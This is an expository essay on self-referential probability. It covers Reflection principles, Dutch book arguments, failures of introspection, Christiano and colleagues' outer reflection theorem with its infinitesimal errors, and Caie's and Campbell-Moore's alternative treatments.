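Dᵣ is the average amount by which r would exceed the credence that your evidence supports. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed, and you know he is eloquent enough to make you certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, heads is 95% likely, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly. Your certainty would then have an expected error of 0.05, so on the supposition that you will be certain of heads tomorrow, you should give heads a credence of 0.95 today.

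A Dutch book can still be made against people who violate unqualified Reflection, so Briggs has to explain why this doesn't show that they are irrational. Someone who gives probability 0.75 to heads and 0.75 to tails will pay $1.50 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $1. She loses money in every possible world, whatever anybody believes there. A person who fears LSQ loses money on her bets only in worlds where she has the beliefs that lead her to make them. Briggs calls her condition *self-doubt* and compares it to believing that one holds two contradictory beliefs. Such a person must be mistaken about something, but she may have excellent evidence for her doubts.

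The repaired principle, Qualified Reflection, allows an agent to doubt that it will be rational in the future. But it follows from the laws of probability only with some further assumptions, one of which is that the agent knows its present conditional credences exactly.

### Which bets assume introspection?

Zollman and Dorst examine what happens without that assumption. There are two ways to complete their story about the coin. In one, the woman is *unstable*. After the coin lands tails, she knows that her credence in heads is 0.5, but she now thinks the coin might have landed heads without her becoming certain of it, a possibility she had ruled out the day before. In the other, she is *non-introspective*. She still knows that heads would have made her certain, so she could infer that the coin landed tails if she knew she was uncertain. But she doesn't know that, and gives a probability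 of 0.5 to already being certain of heads.

The unstable woman is open to a Dutch book under any betting rules, but whether the non-introspective woman is depends on the rules. If she has to post a price for every ticket and sees that she is about to post $0.50 for heads, she can infer that the coin landed tails. She can also infer this from her answers if the bookie proposes bets and reacts to what she says. He might buy ten tickets on heads from her today for $5 and offer one back tomorrow for $0.99. She will refuse only if the coin landed tails, and he can then sell her twenty tickets on heads for $10. She loses money unless she too learns from her refusal, in which case she becomes introspective and stops violating Reflection.

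Under a third set of rules, the bookie must decide today what to offer on both days, regardless of which bets the woman accepts. No fixed offers can guarantee that the non-introspective woman loses. Her credence tomorrow will either be the same as today's or be certainty in the truth, so she would happily leave any decision until then. She could obey Reflection by ignoring the news of heads and always staying at 0.5, but in her own view this would never lead to better decisions and would sometimes lead to worse ones. With fixed offers, the argument for Reflection works against someone who is certain to be introspective tomorrow, but not against her.

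Under the first two sets of rules, the argument lets her acquire introspection without stating it as a premise. It assumes that everyone knows she acts reliably on her credences, so each of her actions is a perfect test of what they are. Zollman and Dorst think that defenders of lasting failures of introspection should question this assumption. If random noise affects the step from belief to action, a woman who accepts an even bet may have a credence of 0.4 rather than 0.5 or more, and she cannot tell which from her behaviour. But noise also means that a loss is no longer certain, because even someone who gives 0.75 to both heads and tails will sometimes refuse one of the bets. Zollman and Dorst leave open how to define a Dutch book for such people.

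### Credences as facts about the world

Roush gives a more basic reason to doubt the demand for introspection. She argues that a person's having a certain credence is a contingent fact, like the number of pigs in Allegheny County, and people can be wrong about contingent facts. She follows Frank Ramsey in treating a degree of belief as a disposition to act, shown by the risks a person is willing to take. People who sincerely deny any prejudice can still choose between otherwise identical résumés by the racial associations of the names. On this view, they are mistaken about what they believe. A machine can make the same mistake if the probability it reports differs from the one that guides its actions.

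Soshichi Uchii argued in 1973 that mistakes of this kind lead to a sure loss. Suppose that a woman's credence in rain is 0.6, but her credence that it is 0.6 is only 0.8. She will accept $0.80 for a ticket that pays the buyer $1 if her credence in rain is 0.6. Since it is 0.6, she is bound to lose $0.20.

Roush replies that, by the same reasoning, anyone who bets on a coin that has landed but is still covered would be irrational. If the coin shows heads, a person who gives heads a probability of 0.8 will also lose $0.20 on such a ticket, but nobody calls her irrational. A Dutch book has to produce a loss in every relevant possibility. The possibility that the woman's credence in rain is not 0.6 is relevant unless we assume that a rational person must know her credences, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

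Miller's principle has a betting argument of its own, and Roush answers it with an alternative principle, *No Gratuitous Interference*:

P(A | P(A) = x) = P(A).

Your degree of belief in a claim A is not, by itself, evidence for or against A. Roush argues that a person who follows this rule is safe from sure loss, however wrong she is about her own credences. The rule applies only when no other claim about probabilities bears on A. This condition excludes sentences equivalent to claims about their own probability, which Michael Caie has used to argue that a rational agent may have to be incoherent.

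Roush's argument treats a failure to know one's own probabilities as ignorance rather than irrationality. Self-knowledge still has value, and one can investigate the ignorance and try to reduce it. For example, an employer who is certain that she has no bias sees no reason to hide the names on applications, but she would see a reason if she were unsure.

Knowing one's credences is also different from approving of them. *Reflective Bayesianism*, an essay by Demski, distinguishes a *simple Bayesian*, who reasons by the laws of probability and updates by conditionalisation, from a *reflective Bayesian*, who also endorses reasoning this way. Similarly, mathematicians who use set theory believe that it is consistent, although the theory cannot prove it. Suppose a simple Bayesian watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up a third of the time and that it comes up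 two thirds of the time. Its favourite hypothesis will keep changing for ever. It would do better to settle on equal credences, so it may prefer to stop updating by conditionalisation.

Demski finds a similar mistake in arguments that an agent will never want to change how it decides because it always takes the action that is best by its own probabilities. An agent that cannot foresee all the results of its own calculations may not know what it will do, so it might prefer to commit in advance to a merely decent choice.

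### Why exact self-knowledge is inconsistent

The objections so far show only that a rational agent may lack introspection. They do not rule out an ideal reasoner that has it, and nothing prevents such introspection for claims about coins and rain. However, van Fraassen warns in a note that applying Reflection without restriction threatens to cause semantic paradoxes, and he limits it to a fixed collection of propositions. Without such a limit, no coherent reasoner can have perfect introspection in a language that can quote its own sentences.

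Let P be a coherent probability function that gives probability 1 to a theory with enough arithmetic, in a language that also has a symbol for P. The exact requirement is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

It uses intervals because the language has a name for every rational number but not for every real one. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which the theory proves

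G ↔ P('G') < 1.

In English, G is "You are not certain of this sentence." The draft that MIRI released uses it to refute the exact requirement, and the *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* gives the argument in one line. Here it is in full:

1. P(G) = P(P('G') < 1), because a coherent function gives provably equivalent sentences the same probability.
2. Suppose that P(G) is less than 1. Then −1 < P(G) < 1, so by the requirement P(−1 < P('G') < 1) = 1.
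3. It follows that P(P('G') < 1) = 1, and so by line 1 that P(G) = 1. This contradicts the supposition, so P(G) is 1.
4. Since 1 lies between −1 and 2, the requirement gives P(−1 < P('G') < 2) = 1.
5. By lines 1 and 3, P(P('G') < 1) = 1.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together give P(−1 < P('G') < 1) = 1.
7. By the requirement, read from right to left, −1 < P(G) < 1. This contradicts line 3.

G is also a problem for Miller's principle. Given that P('G') is 0.7, G is true, so its conditional probability is 1 rather than 0.7. If we condition on P('G') being 1 instead, G is false and its conditional probability is 0. The principle therefore fails for any value to which the reasoner gives a positive probability. A version of G about tomorrow's credence causes the same problem for van Fraassen's Reflection, even if the reasoner doesn't expect its judgment to be impaired.

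The proof uses the right-to-left direction of the requirement only once, in line 7. The left-to-right direction already rules out most errors. For example, a reasoner whose probability for φ is 0.2 cannot be certain that this probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The right-to-left direction adds something only at the ends of an interval, where it prevents a reasoner whose probability is exactly b from being certain that it is below b. Line 7 needs this for b = 1, the probability that line 3 derives for G.

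The difficulty with the 0.3 threshold arises for a probabilistic liar with any threshold p above 0 and up to 1. A reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly must give the liar sentence probability 1 if its probability is below p, and probability 0 if it is p or higher, so no probability meets the requirement.

Self-reference causes trouble only when there is such a jump. Van Fraassen discusses a concept of modesty where the more strongly you believe that you are modest, the less likely you are to be so. Suppose that if you believe it to degree x, your chance of being modest is 1 − x. Then a belief of degree 1/2 is exactly right. Any response that falls continuously from 1 to 0 as the belief rises from 0 to 1 must equal the belief at some point, but the response to a probabilistic liar jumps from 1 to 0 without taking any value in between.

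No coherent reasoner can meet the demand to know its own probabilities exactly, so the demand is a poor candidate for a requirement of rationality. We can restrict it to a certain class of sentences, as van Fraassen does, or apply it to every sentence but drop its right-to-left half, which leaves the outer reflection principle.

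## How can a probability function refer to itself without contradiction?

In their 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano and his colleagues proved that a coherent probability function can satisfy the outer reflection principle for every sentence of its own language. They start with any consistent theory T that has enough arithmetic and can compare rational numbers, and they add the new symbol P to its language. They then show that there is a function P, defined on all sentences of the extended language, with three properties:

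- P is coherent.
- P gives probability 1 to every axiom of T.
- For every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits the idea to Christiano and its development to a series of workshops. Yudkowsky writes in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the four participants spent a week proving that one version after another could not work or would not help a self-modifying AI. A version that looked as if it might work came a day after the workshop was supposed to end.

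The third property is interesting only because φ may contain P. The misprint mentioned earlier restricted the property to sentences of the original language, for which probabilities of 0 and 1 would be enough. One could pick a single model of T and let P('φ') be 1 if φ is true in it and 0 if φ is false, which is just the second level of Tarski's hierarchy. With the misprint corrected, no such assignment works, because the probability of the probabilistic liar W can be neither 0 nor 1.

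### From sentences to random theories

Weights on models are awkward to handle in a proof, so the draft characterises coherence by three conditions on the sentences themselves:

- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth.
- P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.

These conditions are too weak to imply that P(φ and ψ) = P(ψ and φ). Several readers tried to derive this equation from them in the comments on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* and failed. The coin language gives a counterexample. Suppose P weights its three models 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as before, for every sentence whose leftmost conjunct is H(1), and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for all other sentences. Since φ, "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" have the same leftmost conjunct, all three conditions hold. But "H(1) and H(2)" gets probability 0.5, while "H(2) and H(1)" gets 0.2.

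The obvious repair is to require that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, which is one of the conditions on Yuan's list. This makes the condition on contradictions superfluous. A contradiction φ is equivalent to both "φ and φ" and "φ and not φ", so the first condition gives P(φ) = 2P(φ), and therefore P(φ) = 0. The readers also found that it is enough to reverse one conjunction in the first condition, making it P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(not ψ and φ). Either repair must be combined with a requirement that no probability is negative, which Yuan takes for granted. Otherwise, weights of 1.5, −0.5 and 0 on the three models would pass the test.

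After these repairs, the earlier procedure, which adds each sentence or its negation at random, yields a consistent completion. It never adds a sentence whose conditional probability is 0, so the sentences added by any stage have positive joint probability and cannot contradict each other. A contradiction in the finished collection would follow from finitely many of its sentences, so it would already have appeared at some stage.

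The completion also contains each sentence φ with probability P(φ). As the collection grows, the conditional probability of φ changes, but at each step the average of its possible new values equals the old one. For example, the conditional probability of H(2) starts at 0.7. With probability 0.8 the procedure adds H(1), and the value falls to 0.625. With probability 0.2 it adds "not H(1)", and the value rises to 1, because at least one of the two tosses lands heads. The average is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. When the procedure reaches φ itself, the value becomes 1 or 0. Since the average is still P(φ), the chance that the value becomes 1 is P(φ).

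A coherent function therefore amounts to a probability distribution over completions. Each completion has a model, and all models of one completion agree on every sentence, so it does not matter which model we choose. Readers pointed out that the models of a theory are too numerous to form a set, and working with completions also avoids this technical problem.

### What the principle requires

The outer reflection principle has a converse with weak inequalities:

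if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To prove the converse, suppose that P(φ) is less than a. Then −1 < P(φ) < a, so by the principle P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('φ') is below a. By coherence, P assigns probability 0 to the claim that P('φ') lies between a and b. The same argument works if P(φ) is greater than b. The converse needs only a positive probability, so a reasoner that gives rain a probability of 0.2 cannot think there is even a 1% chance that this probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

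The probabilistic liar W is a sentence equivalent to P('W') < 0.3. Coherence requires P to give W and the sentence P('W') < 0.3 the same probability.

- If P(W) were 0.29, P would be certain that P('W') is below 0.3, so P(W) would be 1.
- If P(W) were 0.31, P would be certain that P('W') is above 0.3, so P(W) would be 0.
- If P(W) is 0.3, P is certain that P('W') lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.299 and 0.301, and so on. The principle does not determine on which side of 0.3 it lies.

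The first two arguments rule out every value below or above 0.3, so P(W) is 0.3. P therefore assigns probability 0.3 to the claim that P('W') is slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to the claim that it is 0.3 or slightly above. The reasoner is certain that its probability for W is over 0.2999, and is uncertain only about whether that probability is below 0.3.

Unlike the liar, a *truth-teller* is true exactly when its own probability is high enough. Let V be equivalent to P('V') > 0.3. If P(V) is above 0.3, P is certain of V, so P(V) is 1. If P(V) is below 0.3, P is certain that V is false, so P(V) is 0. If P(V) is exactly 0.3, the principle again leaves open whether P('V') is above or below 0.3, and P can give V probability 0.3. Both the principle and coherence allow P(V) to be 0, 0.3 or 1. In classical logic, Löb's theorem answers the corresponding question, which Henkin asked. In *Meditations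 on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) tried to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem to analyse truth-tellers, but failed.

Finding a possible probability for W is not enough to show that a suitable function P exists, because P has to satisfy, all at once, infinitely many sentences about their own and each other's probabilities.

### Why such a function exists

One reader of Yudkowsky's announcement had once connected the output of an electronic NOT gate to its own input. The reader suspected that the output might oscillate between 0 and 1, but the voltage settled in between. Christiano and his colleagues prove that an assignment of probabilities to all sentences can settle in a similar way.

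**The set of candidates.** Let A be the set of all coherent functions on the extended language that give probability 1 to T. Each of them is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence, so it can be pictured as a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions. A sequence of such functions converges if the probabilities of each sentence converge. Three facts about A matter:

- A is not empty. T is consistent, so it has a completion, and the function that gives 1 to every sentence in the completion and 0 to every other sentence belongs to A.
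- A is *convex*, which means that any mixture of two members, such as 40% of one and 60% of the other, is also a member. Mixing two functions just mixes their distributions over completions.
- A is *compact*, which here means that every sequence in A has a subsequence that converges to a member of A. To find one, choose a subsequence on which the probabilities of the first sentence converge, thin it out so that those of the second sentence converge too, and continue in this way. The first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on, form a sequence that converges on every sentence. Its limit is coherent because each condition for coherence involves at most three sentences and still holds in the limit.

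**The map.** For any function Q in A, let R(Q) be the set of all sentences a < P('φ') < b for which a < Q(φ) < b. Together they describe Q to any desired precision. Let f(Q) be the set of all functions in A that give probability 1 to every sentence in R(Q). A reasoner with a function from f(Q) is convinced that the symbol P describes Q, although its own probabilities may be quite different from Q's. The theorem requires a function P that belongs to f(P), so that the function the reasoner believes itself to have is the one it actually has. The table shows what f does to the liar W and the truth-teller V:

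| Probability that Q gives the sentence | Probability of W for members of f(Q) | Probability of V for members of f(Q) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| exactly 0.3 | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

On a graph, the response to W runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.3, and continues along the bottom. Response and belief are equal on the diagonal line, which crosses this graph at 0.3. The vertical segment fills the gap that the previous section's exact requirement left there. For V, the diagonal meets the graph at 0, 0.3 and 1.

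**The fixed-point theorem.** L. E. J. Brouwer proved that a continuous function from a compact, convex, finite-dimensional set to itself has a fixed point, a point that it maps to itself. Shizuo Kakutani extended the result to maps like f, which assign a set of points to each point. His theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, so the proof needs a later generalisation by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. Their theorem guarantees a function P in f(P) if A is non-empty, convex and compact, every f(Q) is non-empty and convex, and f has a *closed graph*, a kind of continuity defined in the last step below.

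**Every f(Q) is non-empty.** If T and R(Q) are consistent together, they have a common completion, which is enough to make f(Q) non-empty. A contradiction would use only finitely many sentences of R(Q). For each φ they mention, these sentences require P('φ') to lie in each of finitely many intervals, which overlap because Q(φ) lies in all of them. We can extend a model of T by setting P('φ') to a rational number in the overlap for each such φ, and setting P to 0 everywhere else. These sentences are then true, and the axioms of T remain true because they do not contain P.

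One reader noticed that this last condition restricts the theorem, because if T is the standard set theory ZFC, its axioms for forming sets cannot use formulas that contain P. Christiano agreed that T could also include axioms about P, provided they are consistent with R(Q) for every coherent Q, but he gave an example of an axiom that fails this requirement. It asserts that there is a set S such that, for each x, the probability that x belongs to S equals the probability that x does not belong to itself. When x is S, the axiom implies that S belongs to itself with probability 1/2, which contradicts R(Q) for most functions Q.

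**Every f(Q) is convex.** If two functions give probability 1 to a sentence, so does any mixture of them. Convexity fails for truth values. If the only candidates were functions with the values 0 and 1, each corresponding to a single completion, then W could only have probability 0 or 1 in the middle row of the table. The vertical segment would shrink to its two endpoints, and the diagonal would pass between them.

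**The graph of f is closed.** Suppose that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and that each Pₙ belongs to f(Qₙ). We have to show that P belongs to f(Q). Let a < Q(φ) < b. Since Qₙ(φ) converges to Q(φ), we have a < Qₙ(φ) < b for all large enough n. For those n, Pₙ assigns probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b, and so does the limit P.

This step depends on the strict inequalities in the principle. One reader asked whether intervals that include their endpoints would allow a two-way version, and was told that the team had tried them "a fair bit" without success. They cannot work, because they would leave no possible value for P(W). If P(W) were at least 0.3, P would have to be certain that P('W') is at least 0.3, so W would have probability 0. If P(W) were less than 0.3, P would be certain of W, so W would have probability 1.

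The fixed-point theorem gives a function P in f(P), and P satisfies the outer reflection principle for every sentence of the extended language. P assigns probability 1 to each of the countably many sentences in R(P), so a random completion drawn according to P contains all of them with probability 1. T is therefore consistent with all of R(P). The proof does not show how to compute P, or even how to define it.

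The same proof shows that P is not unique. Suppose we keep only the members of A that give the truth-teller V probability 1. If Q is one of them, then by the table every function in f(Q) also gives V probability 1, so the fixed-point theorem applies to this smaller set and yields a function that satisfies the principle and gives V probability 1. The same argument yields another that gives V probability 0. For the value 0.3, we keep only the functions that give V probability 0.3, both in A and in each f(Q), and the middle row ensures that some remain in each f(Q). The theory T and the principle therefore allow different self-confirming sets of beliefs about oneself.

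Averaging two functions that satisfy the principle can produce one that does not. If one function assigns V probability 1 and the other assigns it probability 0, their equal mixture assigns V probability 0.5. The principle then requires the mixture to assign probability 1 to the claim that P('V') lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but the mixture assigns probability 0.5 to a value near 1 and 0.5 to a value near 0. The functions that satisfy the principle therefore do not form a convex set, which is why the proof considers separately the function that a reasoner has and the function that it believes it has.

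### Certain and infinitesimally wrong

P gives probability 0.3 to the claim that P('W') is less than 0.3. But it also gives probability 1 to the claims that P('W') is greater than 0.29, greater than 0.299, and so on for every rational number below 0.3. No real number meets all these conditions, but any finite number of them can be met together, so there are models that satisfy them all. In such a model, P('W') is less than 0.3 by an *infinitesimal*, a number that is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. The reciprocal of an infinitesimal is larger than every ordinary number, so the model must contain natural numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest, which makes it a *nonstandard* model.

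W leaves open whether the other 70% of the probability could go to ordinary models. The sentence G from the previous section, "You are not certain of this sentence", shows that it cannot. P(G) is still 1, because the earlier proof uses only the half of the exact requirement that the outer reflection principle keeps. Since G is equivalent to P('G') < 1, P assigns probability 1 to P('G') being less than 1. It also assigns probability 1 to P('G') exceeding each rational number below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99. All the probability therefore goes to nonstandard models.

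We can also describe this drawback without models. For each ordinary number n, the reasoner is certain that P('G') is greater than 1 − 1/n. But it is also certain that P('G') is less than 1, and therefore that this bound fails for some n. A theory that proves every instance of a claim and also proves that there is an exception is called *ω-inconsistent*. Such a theory can be consistent, but its claims cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. The reasoner is also wrong about itself, because it is certain that P('G') is less than 1 but assigns G probability 1.

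When a reader of the announcement raised essentially this case as a possible flaw, the reply was that P can be wrong about its own values by an infinitesimal amount, so it should not be expected to get exact comparisons right. These errors need not affect ordinary arithmetic. If T is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, the existence proof works unchanged, P gives every such sentence probability 1, and all of them are true in the nonstandard models. Only sentences that contain P can have the wrong truth value in those models.

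Another reader suggested thinking about these models in terms of standard parts. Any number in a nonstandard model that lies between two ordinary numbers is infinitesimally close to exactly one real number, called its *standard part*. By the outer reflection principle, it is certain that the standard part of P('φ') is P(φ), for every φ. Rounding the model's probabilities to their standard parts therefore gives the actual probabilities. The reader imagined an agent that computes an endless series of approximations to its probabilities, with the infinitesimals recording how the approximations behave as they approach their limit, but admitted that this picture was "rather handwavy".

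Self-reference also prevents any single completion from having positive probability under a function that satisfies the principle, whereas in the coin example three models shared all the weight. Let φ be a sentence with positive probability, and let p be a rational number between one third and two thirds of P(φ). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to the claim that "φ and D" has probability less than p. If the probability of "φ and D" were below p, P would assign D probability 1, so "φ and D" would have probability P(φ), which is above p. If it were above p, P would assign D probability 0, so "φ and D" would also have probability 0. The probability of "φ and D" is therefore exactly p, and neither "φ and D" nor "φ and not D" has more than two thirds of the probability of φ. Any completion that contains φ contains one of these two sentences, and we can divide that sentence in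 the same way. After n divisions, the completion has probability at most (2/3)ⁿ, so its probability is 0. The "weights on models" in the definition of coherence must therefore be spread continuously, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of being any particular number.

The infinitesimal error also blocks the argument about Santa Claus that underlies Löb's theorem. Let θ be a sentence with a probability below 1, such as "Santa Claus exists", and let C be equivalent to "If P('C') > 0, then P('θ') = 1". If P(C) is positive, then P assigns probability 1 to "P('C') > 0", so it assigns a positive probability to "P('θ') = 1". By the converse of the principle, P(θ) is then 1, which contradicts our choice of θ. So P(C) must be 0. But then C is true of the actual function P, because the condition "P('C') > 0" fails. In the original argument, we would now assert C and infer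 that Santa Claus exists. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* explains that P cannot take this step, because recognising that C holds would require infinite precision. P assigns probability 1 to P('C') being positive, though smaller than any ordinary fraction.

### Gluts and gaps

The outer reflection principle requires P to assign probability 1 to true claims about its own values, but does not directly forbid assigning probability 1 to false ones. In the discussion of the announcement, Demski objected that theories of truth can already do something similar. A T-sentence has two halves, "if φ, then φ is true" and "if φ is true, then φ". Keeping only the first half makes too many sentences true, including some sentences along with their negations, which philosophers call a *glut*. Keeping only the second makes too few sentences true and leaves *gaps*. The outer reflection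 principle resembles the first half, and Demski asked whether assigning probability 1 to every sentence of the form a < P('φ') < b would trivially satisfy it.

Christiano replied that coherence prevents this, because P cannot be certain both that P('φ') is below 0.5 and that it is above 0.5. Because being certain of a false claim would rule out being certain of the true one, the principle has the weak-inequality converse derived above, which corresponds to the missing half. Demski then proposed a stronger version: if P is certain that P('φ') lies strictly between a and b, then P(φ) does too. Christiano pointed out that the proof fails at the endpoints. The sentence G is a counterexample, because P is certain that P('G') lies strictly between −1 and 1, but P(G) is 1.

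They ended up agreeing that the remaining objection is that P accepts some strict inequalities that are false and rejects some weak ones that are true. For example, it is certain that P('G') < 1, which is false, and it gives probability 0 to P('G') ≥ 1, which is true. Christiano suggested that the theory works because the infinitesimal glut on one side fits the infinitesimal gap on the other. He considered the limitation modest and compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between rounded decimal numbers.

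I think the reply succeeds against the charge of triviality because, unlike a glut theory, a coherent probability function never accepts both a sentence and its negation.

 

Another participant shared Demski's disappointment and worried about "leaving money on the table", since a small error is satisfying only if one knows that nothing better is possible. G and W resolve much of this worry. G rules out the stronger converse, and W rules out intervals that include their endpoints, so any improvement would have to keep these comparisons unchanged.

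Infinitesimals also appear in *Infinitesimally False*, a later essay that Demski co-wrote, which tries to keep a truth predicate. It starts from a logic by Jan Łukasiewicz in which sentences have degrees of truth from 0 to 1. If a sentence has degree v, its negation has degree 1 − v, so the liar sentence can have degree 1/2 and satisfy its T-sentence. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable degrees exist for any finite set of sentences.

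But Greg Restall found a sentence that can't consistently have any real number as its degree of truth. In this logic, one way of joining n copies of a sentence multiplies its shortfall from 1 by n, until the degree reaches 0. Restall's sentence asserts that for some n, the combination of n copies of itself is false. If its degree is 1, every combination also has degree 1, so its degree should be 0. If its degree is less than 1, a long enough combination has degree 0, so its degree should be 1.

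The essay proposes to cap n at an infinitely large number N and give the sentence a degree of 1 − 1/(N + 1), which is infinitesimally less than 1. The largest combination then falls short of 1 by N/(N + 1), which is exactly the degree the sentence should have. The essay does not claim to prove that the resulting theory is consistent, and it warns that limiting "for all" and "there is" to N cases may leave a theory with fewer numbers than Peano arithmetic. Christiano's theorem avoids this difficulty because it keeps classical logic and all of T, and allows only the reasoner's beliefs about its own probabilities to be infinitesimally wrong.

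## What other logics allow probabilities to refer to themselves?

The function that Christiano and his colleagues found keeps classical logic and coherence, but it is slightly wrong about its own values. Other logics avoid contradiction by giving up something else. The test case is again the sentence W, which is equivalent to P('W') < 0.3.

### Caie's incoherent agent

Situations like W can arise without any coding of sentences. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts a story about Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice is very bad at pretending, so she will get the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. Andy Egan and Adam Elga have argued that someone in Alice's position should not believe that her promotion depends on her credence in this way. The same response doesn't work for W, because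 arithmetic alone proves that W is equivalent to P('W') < 0.3.

Michael Caie drew a different conclusion in 2013. W is provably equivalent to P('W') < 0.3, so coherence requires an agent to give both sentences the same credence. But if she gives W a credence of 0.3 and is aware of it, she gives P('W') < 0.3 a credence of 0. If her credence in W were 0.2, she would have to give P('W') < 0.3 a credence of 1. So if rationality requires her to be aware of her credences, it seems to require her to be incoherent.

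Caie also challenged the usual arguments for coherence, one of which is about accuracy. Each credence incurs a penalty, the square of its distance from 1 if the sentence is true and from 0 if it is false. For ordinary sentences, any incoherent credences have a coherent rival with a lower total penalty whatever the facts are. But an agent's credence in W helps to determine the facts. Caie holds that she should therefore consider only the penalty she would incur if she actually adopted the credences in question. For W and its negation, this gives:

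| Credence in W | Credence in not-W | Is W true? | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | yes | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | no | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 1 | no | 0.09 + 0 = 0.09 |

No coherent pair does better than 0.18, and no pair at all does better than 0.09, so the rule selects incoherent credences.

Dutch book arguments do not help defend coherence here, because a bookie can profit from any credence the agent has in W, and the most she can do is limit her loss. If her credence is 0.3 or more, W is false, and she will pay at least $0.30 for a worthless ticket. If it is less than 0.3, W is true, and she will sell a ticket for less than $0.30 and then have to pay $1 on it.

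Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and extended the reply in her thesis. She shows that his way of assessing credences can also require negative credences, different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and failures of the introspection that created the problem. The credences it requires also depend on how one measures inaccuracy. She proposes that an agent should instead estimate the accuracy of possible credences using her current credences. In response to the Dutch book, she suggests that the agent should not bet at the prices her credences set in this case.

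I find the reply persuasive, because the winning pair in the table describes a strange state of mind. The agent is certain that W is false, but gives it a credence of 0.3 because a lower credence would make it true. She has chosen her credence for its effects, as one chooses an action. However, the reply does not offer a better credence, because an agent who knows her credence in W always expects a different one to be more accurate.

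### Ranges instead of numbers

Perhaps W should not have a single probability. *How to express self-referential probability* develops this idea with *probabilistic modal structures*. Such a structure is a collection of possible worlds, each with its own ordinary facts and a set of weights on all the worlds that represents what the agent believes there. At each world, the agent's probability for a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where the sentence is true.

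For example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three possible worlds, one for each colour. In the yellow world, she assigns probability 1 to yellow. In the blue and red worlds, she assigns 1/2 to blue and 1/2 to red. In either of those two worlds, she is also certain that her probability for blue is 1/2, because she assigns blue that probability in both.

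When probability is an operator, this rule settles every sentence, because we can start with the innermost claim and work outwards. We can't do this with W, which has no innermost claim. The agent's probabilities are the same in the blue and red worlds, so W is true in both or in neither. She would therefore have to give W probability 1 or 0, and as before, neither value works.

Abandoning her introspection can remove the contradiction for W, but Campbell-Moore uses a sentence found by Vann McGee to show that this is not enough. Suppose there are two worlds, and in each she is certain that she is in the other. W can then be true in one and false in the other without contradiction. For McGee's sentence, let C₁ be the claim that a sentence Z has probability 1, let C₂ be the claim that C₁ has probability 1, and so on. The diagonal lemma lets us choose Z to be equivalent to "At least one of C₁,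 C₂, C₃, … is false." Now take any structure with finitely many worlds.

- Suppose that Z is false in some world. Then C₁, C₂ and all the others are true there, so the agent gives probability 1 to Z and to each of them. The worlds where all these sentences are true must then have total weight 1. But there are no such worlds, since Z is true only where one of the others is false.
- Therefore Z is true in every world. It follows that C₁ is true in every world, then that C₂ is, and so on. But then Z is false.

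The argument also works for infinitely many worlds if the weights are *countably additive*, which implies that if every claim in an infinite list has probability 1, their conjunction does too. Campbell-Moore leaves open whether any structure without this property can give every sentence a truth value in every world.

Her solution is to leave some sentences undecided, as Kripke did for truth. At the start, no sentence has a value in any world. At each later stage, "φ has probability at least r" becomes true in a world if the worlds where φ is already true have a total weight of at least r. It becomes false if the worlds where φ is already false have a total weight of more than 1 − r, since its probability can then no longer reach r. Suppose the agent gives three worlds a weight of 1/3 each, and φ is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. Then "φ has probability at least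 0.3" is true and "φ has probability at least 0.7" is false. "φ has probability at least 0.5" has no value, because it depends on the third world. The probability of φ is the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

Later stages only give values to sentences that lack them, so the process ends at a fixed point. In the urn example, "the ball is blue" gets its value at the first stage, the claim that its probability is 1/2 at the second, and the claim that the agent is certain of this at the third. W never gets a value in any world, because P('W') < 0.3 could become true or false only if W were already true or false in some world. The probability of W is therefore the whole range from 0 to 1. But "0 = 0 or W" is true in every world, so it has probability 1.

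The drawback is that "W or not W" also has the range from 0 to 1, because Kleene's rules leave it undecided. A coherent function would have to give it 1. But the construction respects countable additivity. If the weights are countably additive, the lower bound for "some number has property A" is the limit of the lower bounds for "0 has A, or 1 has A, …, or n has A", and likewise for the upper bounds. Christiano's function violates this condition, as the example of G showed.

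### Introspection with a truth predicate

The agent in the urn example always knows her own weights, but the usual introspection principle still fails for W. To obtain a classical language, *How to express self-referential probability* closes off the fixed point, as Kripke did, and treats every undecided claim about truth or probability as not holding. The claim that W does not have a probability of at least 0.3 is then correct. The usual principle would require the agent to be certain of this claim, but her probability for it ranges from 0 to 1.

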